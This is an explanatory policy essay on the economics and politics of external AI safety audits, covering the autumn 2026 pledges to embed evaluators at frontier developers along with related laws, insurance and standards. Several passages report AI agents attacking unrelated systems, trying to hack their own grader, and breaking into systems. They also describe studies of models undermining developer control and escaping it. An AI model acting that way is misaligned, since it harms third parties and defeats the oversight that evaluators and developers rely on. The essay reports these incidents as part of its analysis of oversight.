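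British MPs don't seem to have treated the announcement as a reason to investigate Anthropic first. On 22 September, ten days after the essay, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited four companies to a hearing on AI security. The questions proposed in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) were general, such as whether safety testing should be compulsory before a model's release. This is only one committee, and it may have chosen its witnesses before the essay appeared.

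### Recruits and customers

Amodei has also argued that going first benefits a company. He says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. When one of these recruits accepts an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. He says that after a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

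If this is right, each adopter makes the practice more attractive to its rivals, as in the threshold models. The pressure could work even if most engineers don't care, because a laboratory that loses three researchers it badly wanted may take their reasons seriously. Amodei thinks it works best when the industry leader adopts first, which fits Heal and Kunreuther's finding that the most influential player may be the best to persuade.

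The evidence is weak, though. Amodei leads the company whose strategy he is defending, and he published the essay in support of laws that would make other companies adopt similar practices. He asked the recruits to give that reason, so the companies they turned down may not have heard their full reasons. He also hears from people who accepted, not from engineers who disliked the idea of auditors and went elsewhere. He doesn't say whether the rivals later adopted the practices or whether the practices included outside audits. A company's records of why candidates declined its offers, before and after a competitor announced an audit, would be much better evidence.

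Amodei says only that a similar effect sometimes occurs with customers. Business customers can value an audit and still choose a supplier on price and performance, so changes in sales would reveal little about audits. A better sign of demand for audits would be buyers starting to ask about them in contracts and asking suppliers without one to explain why. In quality certification, that kind of demand mattered more than competitors' example.

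### Investors

Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 was an important test of whether candour had damaged the company, and the offering succeeded. By then investors had seen the AISI incident, METR's reviews and the headlines about acceleration. Calvin had also criticised Anthropic for abandoning its commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. On 5 November Chan and Huamani reported that the company was planning what could be the biggest initial public offering ever.

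This makes it unlikely that disclosure had done Anthropic serious commercial harm, but it doesn't rule out an adverse signal. The harm from suspicion is *k* × *D(a)*, so investors may have thought no worse of the company, or they may have thought worse of it without caring much. They might even have welcomed METR's findings, since news that a company is improving its models twice as fast as before may please shareholders even if it alarms regulators. No one knows what the shares would have sold for if Anthropic had published less.

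An event study could estimate the effect by comparing a company's share price just before and just after an announcement, allowing for movements in the wider market. Telang and Wattal's study of software flaws used this method. But Anthropic's shares were not yet publicly traded when METR's reviews came out, so an event study can't measure how investors reacted to them or to the company's earlier disclosures.

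Even now, a single announcement would not be enough to show how audits affect share prices. If a developer's share price typically moves by 5% in a day for unrelated reasons, and announcing an audit lowers it by 1%, researchers would need about 100 such announcements to distinguish the average effect from noise. They would also have to separate announcements of an audit from announcements of its results, and few developers will ever make 100 of either.

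### Other explanations for slow adoption

Audits could stay rare for several other reasons, even if nobody thought badly of the first adopters. If being audited makes a company look bad, companies should be more willing to have a private audit than a public one, and more willing to have a public one as more of their rivals do. The other explanations lead to different predictions.

| Obstacle | What would point to it rather than to an adverse signal |
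|---|---|
| Cost and delay | Developers accept a free, quick audit even if the auditor announces it |
| Immature methods | Developers volunteer for well-established checks and decline experimental ones, whatever their rivals do |
| Trade secrets | Developers gladly announce audits but restrict what auditors see or publish |
| Legal liability | Developers refuse even private audits, but accept once the findings can't be used against them in court |
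| Few people understand the results | Buyers ignore audits until someone explains them, then reward the audited developer |

Cost is a poor explanation for the largest developers. Hundreds of thousands of dollars matter to a small firm but hardly to a company the size of Anthropic. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models. A delayed release could matter more, but METR's reviews in October and November came well after the models they covered were in use, so they don't show whether Anthropic would have waited for them.

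Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had their first joint assessment in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, despite immature methods and concerns about trade secrets. Taking part together would have appealed to companies that feared suspicion, because none of them stood out. It would also have appealed to companies that didn't want to spend time on an assessment while their rivals spent it on new models.

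There is direct evidence that trade secrets limit what the public learns. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its November conclusions, and that the company's stated aim was to avoid helping other developers. But the assessment still went ahead, and Anthropic let METR publish an unflattering verdict, as one would expect from a company that worries more about competitors than about how an assessment looks. Byrne's request for a confidential copy offers a further test. A company concerned only with secrecy should be willing to let MPs read the report under strict enough conditions. If it refuses however strict the conditions, it may have another motive, or it may not trust politicians to keep a secret.

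The effect of legal liability is harder to judge from public behaviour, because a company that avoids a test on its lawyers' advice is unlikely to say so. A written finding that a model is dangerous could become evidence for anyone the model later harms, so keeping an audit private would protect a company's reputation but not its legal position. Anthropic published its hacking incidents and notified the victims anyway, which suggests that fear of lawsuits does not always prevent disclosure. Its lawyers might have advised differently if the break-ins had caused expensive damage.

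Finally, an audit may earn a company too little because few customers understand it. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models competition between a reliable AI service and a faster, cheaper one. The reliable company can pay for a truthful certificate, but only some users know what it means. Suppose greater reliability is worth $10 a month to each user and slower answers cost each user $3 a month in inconvenience. If 20% of users understand the certificate, the average perceived benefit is $2, so the reliable service looks $1 worse on average. If 60% understand it, the average perceived benefit rises to $6 and the reliable service looks $3 better.

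In this model nobody mistrusts a certified company, but reliable services may never appear, even where they would make users as a whole better off. Clearer reports would solve that problem without rivals having to act together. If people instead saw an audit as evidence of trouble, a clearer announcement might only lead more of them to notice the audit.

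## Did the pledges of autumn 2026 tip the industry?

Between September and December 2026, the leaders of most of the big American AI developers promised to let outsiders check their work. The promises came close together, which may suggest that the industry passed a tipping point. Whether it did depends on why the companies made them and how many have since allowed outside checks.

### From the Hugging Face attack to a White House deadline

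In the summer of 2026, a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The incident became known by the name of one target, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Amodei writes that agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small. METR published an investigation on 26 August.

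Outside evaluators usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such a test could not have caught the attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, a safety evaluator, stood to benefit from this conclusion because it was preparing to place its own staff inside AI companies, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

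Other efforts were already under way. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed a public statement. In an essay the same month, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on the one American stockbrokers use to regulate themselves. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), citing CNN, reports that the essay led Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to discuss a body that would test advanced models before deployment.

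On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders with ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trained its models and how the finished models behaved. He called on governments to require the same of other developers.

Four other executives endorsed the idea within about thirty hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, posted on X about an hour after Amodei. OpenAI's Sam Altman followed after two and a half hours, Hassabis after nine and Microsoft's Satya Nadella after thirty. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, links to the posts, whose identification numbers encode these times. The letter's more than 100 signatories asked all frontier developers to embed evaluators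 and set out five conditions for doing it credibly.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. Microsoft did not sign, although Nadella had endorsed embedded evaluators two weeks earlier.

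Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI named four outside assessors on 16 November. On 3 December, the six signers met the president's AI task force and agreed on the following deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

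### What each company has agreed to

Anthropic and OpenAI have published the most detail about their evaluators. The accord's deadlines indicate only that the other signers will hire an auditor.

| Company | Who evaluates | What they may see | Who can redact | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, with six staff; also SecureBio and Accenture | For METR, much the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic, within categories set in advance | METR took no payment for its autumn assessment but had free use of models |
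| OpenAI | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the assessor | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Google, Meta, Nvidia, SpaceX | An external auditor, due by 31 December | Not specified in the deadlines | Not specified | Not specified |
| Microsoft | Has not signed the accord | | | |

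Part of what Amodei pledged in September already existed, because METR had started work at Anthropic before then. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews.

The October arrangement gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and internal tools. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides whether a particular fact falls within a category. As a check on this power, METR has the right to tell readers when Anthropic has redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on it. METR used this right in its November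 assessment, which included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has begun talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI's programme is a set of separate pilots. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training. Transluce will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect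 problems such as deception.

The fullest account of the terms is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff get six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning and a large number of transcripts. OpenAI reviews and approves each staff member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

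Transluce controls the content of its report, within two limits. OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. The safety committee will get the full version. The limit on internal-only models matters because the Hugging Face attack arose well before release. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, the committee would learn of it, but Transluce could not publish the finding.

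In a pilot announced on 27 August, Google used a cryptographically secure environment so that neither the evaluator nor the developer had to trust the other (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Ordinarily, either the evaluator sends its test questions to the developer, who could then train a model on them, or the developer hands over a valuable model. The model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks*). This method could remove one honest reason to refuse a test, the fear of losing trade secrets. But a sealed test of a model doesn't reveal whether staff follow the company's safety procedures, which embedded evaluators are partly there to check. The pilot also came two weeks before Amodei's pledge, so it can't have been a response to it.

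### Promises that shrank

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce describes its own access as "not comparable" to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages.

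Under Apollo's rules for conversations, OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer worried about both a model and her job would probably keep quiet. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

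OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's outside assurance work, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks both sides have a point. He praises OpenAI's choice of assessors and is glad it did this without being forced to. But he notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, much stronger pledge. He hopes the pilot will lead OpenAI to fulfil that pledge rather than back away from it.

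The accord is easier to fulfil. It has no penalty for companies that break it and no one to enforce it. Duball reports that the signers are "morally" bound, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord "nonbinding". Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The published deadlines would allow a company to hire an accounting firm on 30 December to confirm that its safety procedures exist on paper, and never publish the findings.

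Anthropic does not claim that voluntary promises are enough. Amodei wants governments to require other developers to host evaluators, and the company aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support the evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

### How independent are the evaluators?

The open letter of 18 September offers a yardstick. It asks that evaluators

- be independent of the companies and control what they publish;
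- come from several organisations with different expertise;
- be open about their methods, their access and the terms they work under;
- have protection from retaliation, including loss of funding;
- get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees.

The known arrangements handle payment well, because METR and Transluce take no money from the developers. In Gujarat, by contrast, the plants paid their pollution auditors. But AI developers still choose who evaluates them, and nobody repeats the evaluators' work to check it, as engineers did with the pollution readings.

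An unpaid evaluator can still want to be invited back. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. If Transluce writes a harsh report in January, OpenAI could offer less access next time, or none. Transluce has partly protected itself by promising to publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so the public would see any such retaliation.

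Goodfire's position is more awkward, because under the letter's terms evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The main audience for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire evidently cares about something besides money, but the letter's condition concerns business ties. Whether Accenture meets the same condition depends on what other work it does with Anthropic.

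Friendships can compromise an evaluator too. Gyges, who objected to METR's social ties with AI companies, compares it with an accounting firm. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to step aside, and Gyges thinks the same rules would exclude METR from evaluating Anthropic. METR disclosed these ties itself, and Gyges gives it credit for that. Strict rules would also exclude many qualified people, since experts in this small field often know each other. A developer could avoid this problem by using several evaluators from different circles, as the letter recommends.

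Evaluators also have little bargaining power. Transluce's chief executive signed the letter in a personal capacity, endorsing access equal to that of highly privileged employees, but two months later Transluce accepted much less. Refusing might have put pressure on OpenAI, or it might have meant that nobody did the assessment. As long as access depends on the developer's consent, evaluators who insist on the full list of conditions risk being replaced by others who don't.

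### What moved the companies?

The companies may have made their pledges in response to the same outside cause rather than to each other, just as people on a street all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain. In the threshold models, by contrast, when one company adopts a practice, others that were waiting for it to do so follow.

The timing suggests that Amodei's example mattered. His commitment came seventeen days after METR published its investigation, and the four endorsements followed within thirty hours. If alarm over the Hugging Face attack had been enough, we would expect pledges sooner. The endorsements also called for the same specific measure, although the companies could have responded to the attack in many other ways.

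But no company can work out in an hour what to show outsiders, how to keep it secure and who may publish what. Executives who answered that fast had either already been considering outside checks, as the talks on a standards body suggest, or were endorsing an idea without having planned to carry it out. Rubio-Licht describes the week before 15 September as chaotic, with growing alarm about AI safety, so some of the clustering may reflect new alarm that reached every company at once.

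Anthropic had worked with METR on several reviews of its risk reports over the previous year, but these had not set off a comparable run of pledges. The autumn rush most likely required both the summer's events, which lowered several companies' thresholds, and Amodei, who then gave those companies the first adopter they needed.

The attack probably lowered thresholds in two ways. It made outside evaluators more useful, because it showed that agents could do damage long before anyone tested the final model. It may also have removed much of the stigma of asking for help. Amodei wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the attack had happened to it, and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models. As with bug bounties, customers who already believe that any developer's agents might misbehave learn little more when a developer invites evaluators.

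The order of the pledges may also have helped. Anthropic, which had a reputation for caution, made its pledge before OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack. If OpenAI had been the first to invite evaluators in, evaluations might have looked like something a company needs only after a disaster.

Government pressure explains more of what happened next. On 15 September, a House committee held a briefing with representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face on AI systems escaping control. Two weeks later, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that signed the accord, though their leaders were not among the five executives the open letter cited. All six companies signed together and could say that the White House had asked, so none of them stood out.

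So the episode is weak evidence about Hanson's barrier. It shows that companies will promise outside checks after a frightening incident, when a respected company has already done so and a president is urging them to. It doesn't show what people would have thought of a developer that volunteered without those pressures, which would be a better test of *D(0)*, the suspicion that falls on the first adopter.

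### Easy to promise, harder to do

An executive can endorse embedded evaluators in a single post, but hosting them takes secure computers, staff time and a willingness to accept publicity about what they find. On the adoption curve, a promise therefore has a much higher *v* than the practice, and a much lower tipping point. An industry can pass the tipping point for pledging to host evaluators while it is still well short of the one for hosting them.

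Pledging does seem to have reached a tipping point. All six signers have promised to use an external auditor, and a large American developer that refused would now have to justify its refusal. Auditing itself is less advanced. By early December at least two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreements with embedded evaluators, but only Anthropic's was close to what Amodei and Altman had described in September.

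The accord sets a deadline for every company, which makes a complete failure to act easy to spot, but companies may now be judged by a weaker promise. If journalists ask in January whether OpenAI has hired an external auditor, it can say yes and point to its November programme, even if the access never becomes employee-like. The deadline will probably have more effect on signers that did not already have outside evaluators.

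### What would show by mid-2027 that the change has held?

The industry's record gives reason for doubt. Delaware Public Media's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that an outside review, published two months before the pledges, found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols. Dropping an evaluator who already works inside the company would at least be more visible than those changes.

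Several of the arrangements have set dates or lengths, so it is possible to check on them. For the later ones, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* offers a standard, recommending that assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly.

| When | Sign that the practice is taking hold | Sign that it is slipping |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Each signer names its auditor and publishes the terms | A company says it has hired one but gives no details |
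| January 2027 | Transluce finishes its pilot and lists what OpenAI refused | The report leaves readers unable to judge the access |
| Early 2027 | OpenAI and Transluce begin a longer assessment with broader access | There is no follow-up, or it has the same limits |
| First half of 2027 | Apollo publishes both of the reports it has promised | Redactions remove most of the evidence |
| End of June 2027 | Evaluators at several companies have each published two quarterly reports | Reports stop after the first one or two |

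Reports from different companies would be more useful if readers could compare them, but Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, is quoted in EconoTimes as saying that inconsistent methods make this hard. She also warns that an evaluator who tests only a model can miss the effect of the software around it, which may let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. METR is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has the best chance to ask two companies the same questions. If both answer its questions about monitoring, for example, readers could tell whether one company's safeguards are better or its evaluators have just seen less.

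The most convincing sign would be a company extending evaluators' access after receiving a damaging report. Anthropic has come closest, since it gave the six staff their desks in October after critical reviews from METR. But by then it had publicly promised the access, and it was about to sell shares to investors who might have noticed if it backed out. An extension in 2027, after another report as unwelcome as November's, would be stronger evidence.

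Evidence from companies that face no deadline would also help. Microsoft has not signed the accord, so if it hosted evaluators on terms like Anthropic's, government pressure would be a less likely explanation. Smaller developers would be an even better test because they get less attention from the White House.

Nobody can be sure that safety audits have become a stable norm in the industry until a company tries to drop them. Suppose that in the spring of 2027 a signer lets its auditor's contract lapse. If customers, recruits and journalists ask why, and the company's rivals keep their own auditors, the industry has probably tipped. If hardly anyone notices and a second company does the same, the practice still depended on the pledges.

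## What could make AI audits standard, and what would each measure change?

A company that has only promised to let auditors in can later refuse them. Laws, customers and insurers could make audits harder to abandon. Legal protection, joint commitments and common standards could help more firms start them. Some of these measures raise *v*, a firm's net benefit from an audit, excluding effects on its reputation. Others change which firms have audits or what people conclude about those firms.

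### When the law requires an audit

If the law requires every firm to have an audit, customers can't infer anything about a firm from its having one. In the market of 1,000 firms, 200 of them troubled, 20% of audited firms would be troubled. Customers would have to rely on the audit findings instead. Suppose auditors give clean reports to 90% of sound firms and 30% of troubled ones. Then only 8% of firms with clean reports are troubled, compared with 64% of the rest. But if lenient auditors pass 98% of sound firms and 90% of troubled ones, 19% of firms with clean reports are troubled. That is so close to the 20% for all firms that a clean report is almost useless. A legal mandate removes the suspicion that falls on early adopters, but makes it much more important that auditors are strict.

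In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the requirement covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. From January 2028, these developers must hire an auditor every year to check how they manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon.

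Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, though the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and describe what kind of information it removed and why.

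A weak audit could still satisfy the law. The developer chooses and pays its auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) says auditors check whether companies comply with their own standards, so a developer that promises little will find it easier to pass. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to read the unredacted report. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and even the larger fine is at most 0.6% of a covered company's annual revenue.

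Even before 2028, the law may affect how people see audits. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. A developer that follows this advice has an innocent explanation for hiring an auditor early, so observers have less reason to suspect a hidden problem. Companies below the revenue threshold don't have that explanation.

Other laws and bills take different approaches.

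| Law or bill | What it does about outside checks | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Signers have outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with exceptions | In force for companies that sign |
| California's SB 53 | Developers say how far outside evaluators were involved | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | Starts January 2027 |
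| Illinois's SB 315 | Requires a yearly independent audit | Audits start January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Private organisations evaluate models, with no binding federal safety standards | Bill in Congress |
| MONITOR Act | Private organisations evaluate models, and the government approves each release | Bill in Congress |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside AI companies | Discussion draft |

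The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it that year, but signing gives a company a convenient way to show that it complies with the EU AI Act. Signers must have their models evaluated by outsiders unless a model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or they have looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. A shortage of evaluators therefore weakens the commitment.

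California and New York do not require audits, but their laws could change what customers infer when a developer doesn't mention any. Large developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, stating how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none has to disclose that, and one that used several does not look boastful or anxious for mentioning them, because the disclosure is compulsory, like a restaurant's hygiene grade. However, a company might be able to make two days of testing sound much like two months. Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe California's law, SB 53, as a way to produce evidence for later policies, and say that the state still needs to strengthen its supply of evaluators.

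The three main bills in Washington differ in who would do the testing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Under it, government evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally, and the commerce secretary could block a model that seemed too dangerous. Developers could not choose a lenient auditor. But most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, and in early December it had only one Republican backer.

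The MONITOR Act would require new frontier models to pass an evaluation before they could be sold. Customers would then know that every new frontier model on sale had met the minimum standard, but they would know which developers had far exceeded it only if the evaluators also published their findings.

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original version scaled its requirements to the size of the developer and would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The revised version and the other two bills leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. If Congress requires audits, Illinois could accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal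 law, so developers would not have to prepare for two sets of requirements.

Some companies want a mandate. In September OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Asking for audits of every developer is less awkward than volunteering alone, particularly for OpenAI, whose agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. A mandate would also make competitors bear the same costs. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, and more than a dozen other organisations told the Senate the same month that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory, independent audits and for safety standards set by the government rather than the companies.

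### When buyers and insurers ask

A buyer can deal only with audited suppliers, which is how quality certification spread. The requirement raises *v* for each supplier and gives each one an explanation for its audit other than hidden problems.

Governments are the obvious buyers to start with. Brundage and colleagues recommend that public purchasers require audits, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence. Actual rules are less demanding. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California recently began requiring AI vendors that want state contracts to address bias, civil rights violations and harmful content, which a vendor can do without letting anyone check its work.

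Buyers of frontier AI also have less power than the manufacturers who demanded quality certificates. A carmaker could usually find another supplier of brake parts, but a hospital that wants one of the best AI models has only a few developers to choose from. If just one of them is audited, insisting on an audit leaves the hospital with a single supplier that can raise its price. The demand is more credible if several large buyers make it together, or if they give developers a year or two to prepare.

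Most businesses also buy AI indirectly, in software that another company has built on a developer's model. DLA Piper says it is unclear how much the published audit reports will affect these vendors and their customers. A vendor could pass its customers' demand for an audit on to the developer, as certified manufacturers did with their own suppliers, but a small vendor has little influence over a frontier developer.

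An insurer can reward a good audit without telling the public about it. Suppose an insurer charges an unaudited developer $10 million a year for cover and an audited one with good results $7 million. An annual audit that costs $1 million then saves the developer a net $2 million a year. The insurer also has a reason to read the report carefully, because it loses money if it gives a discount to a troubled firm.

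This works only if insurers cover AI risks. Some have asked governments whether they may exclude them. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle these requests quickly and to require any frontier developer that wants a public contract to have explicit cover for AI risks. If ordinary policies don't mention AI, a developer may assume it is covered while its insurer assumes it is not, and neither has much reason to pay for an audit.

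Insurance is also better suited to common losses than to catastrophes. Illinois counts an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than $1 billion in property damage. An insurer whose policy pays at most $100 million loses the same amount whether the damage is $100 million or $50 billion. It would therefore ask auditors to concentrate on the fraud and data leaks that produce most claims, rather than on a rare disaster that would bankrupt the developer anyway.

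### Protecting people who look for problems

Legal protection for audit findings makes it harder for victims' lawyers to use them against a developer. This matters most to firms that expect bad findings, so the protection could lead more firms with safety problems to get audited, which would make an audit less reassuring. The protection would still be worthwhile if auditors found dangerous flaws and the firms fixed them.

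California considered strong legal protection for certified AI developers but rejected it. Under a 2025 draft of the state's SB 813, described by the law firm Pillsbury, certified developers would have had a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage even if they had been careless, though not if they had caused the harm through intentional misconduct. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit under the state's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm. The audit's findings may therefore help a developer persuade a court that it was careful, or help the other side if they are bad.

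Illinois's law, like California's, exempts incident reports from public-records requests. It also exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers. These exemptions do not make developers immune from lawsuits. The law also forbids developers to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Without that exception, a company might say as little as possible for fear of being wrong.

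Liability rules affect how much protection developers need for honest testing. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a developer had to pay whether or not it had been careless, a report proving that it knew about a flaw would make less difference to the outcome, and the developer would have more reason to find the flaw early. But if victims have to prove carelessness, a developer can benefit from not knowing about flaws, and protection for honest testing matters more.

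Outside researchers may have to break a developer's terms of use to test a model's safeguards, so the developer could close their accounts or threaten to sue. Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practices. Developers could start by promising not to act against such researchers, as many software companies have. This would be quicker than passing a law, but a company could withdraw its promise after an embarrassing discovery.

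Protection also needs conditions, as in American aviation. A rule for AI could protect a developer that reports a flaw and fixes it within a set time, but not one that reports it and releases the model unchanged.

### Moving together

A joint commitment, such as the White House accord, means that no company stands out, and firms that were each waiting for another to start can begin on the same day. This changes who adopts audits, but it doesn't make them cheaper or more useful. One company could also pledge to host auditors once, say, three named competitors have agreed to do so.

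A commitment that every company must sign may have to suit the least willing company. If five developers would give auditors access to their staff and the sixth would offer only documents, they may all settle for documents. Adoption would then look universal, but customers would learn little from it, and the companies that were willing to do more could say they had done what the industry agreed.

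Agreements between competitors may also be illegal. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. A slowdown could hurt customers by making them wait longer for better products. An agreement to hire auditors doesn't directly limit what companies sell or charge. It would carry more legal risk if the companies also agreed to delay their models, refused to work with particular auditors or used the audits to learn about each other's plans.

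Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Regulators can issue guidance on which discussions they consider acceptable, much as Nelson Gaskill's letter reassured manufacturers who met to compare their costs in the 1920s. But guidance would not prevent customers from suing. An exemption written into law could prevent that, although companies might then try to disguise an ordinary cartel as a safety agreement. If the law required audits, companies would not need to agree with one another to adopt them.

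### Common standards

Customers can't compare two audits without knowing how closely each auditor looked. Common standards change what people learn from an audit and give good developers more reason to pay for a demanding one.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. They recommend Level 1, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors would see more non-public information, rely less on what the company tells them, and examine risks across the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

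A higher audit level doesn't mean a company is safer. Suppose one developer's Level 1 audit finds nothing wrong, while another's Level 2 audit finds two serious flaws. The second developer may have worse safeguards, or its auditors may have seen things the first developer's auditors could not. Customers will prefer the second developer if they look only at the levels, but the first if they look only at the findings, so reports need to give both and explain what the auditors were unable to check.

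Audit findings also need to expire. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when those no longer hold. If a developer retrains a model a week after its audit, a certificate for the old version could be worse than none, because customers would be relying on tests of a model they no longer use.

California has started by setting standards for auditors rather than for tests. SB 813 requires a state agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", though companies don't have to hire one. The agency will consider their expertise, methods and conflicts of interest, and set out procedures for suspending them. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a companion law will bar unregistered auditors starting in January 2029 and let the public report misconduct by registered ones. The companion law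 covers audits of the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law, so it may not apply to an evaluator who only tests how a model behaves.

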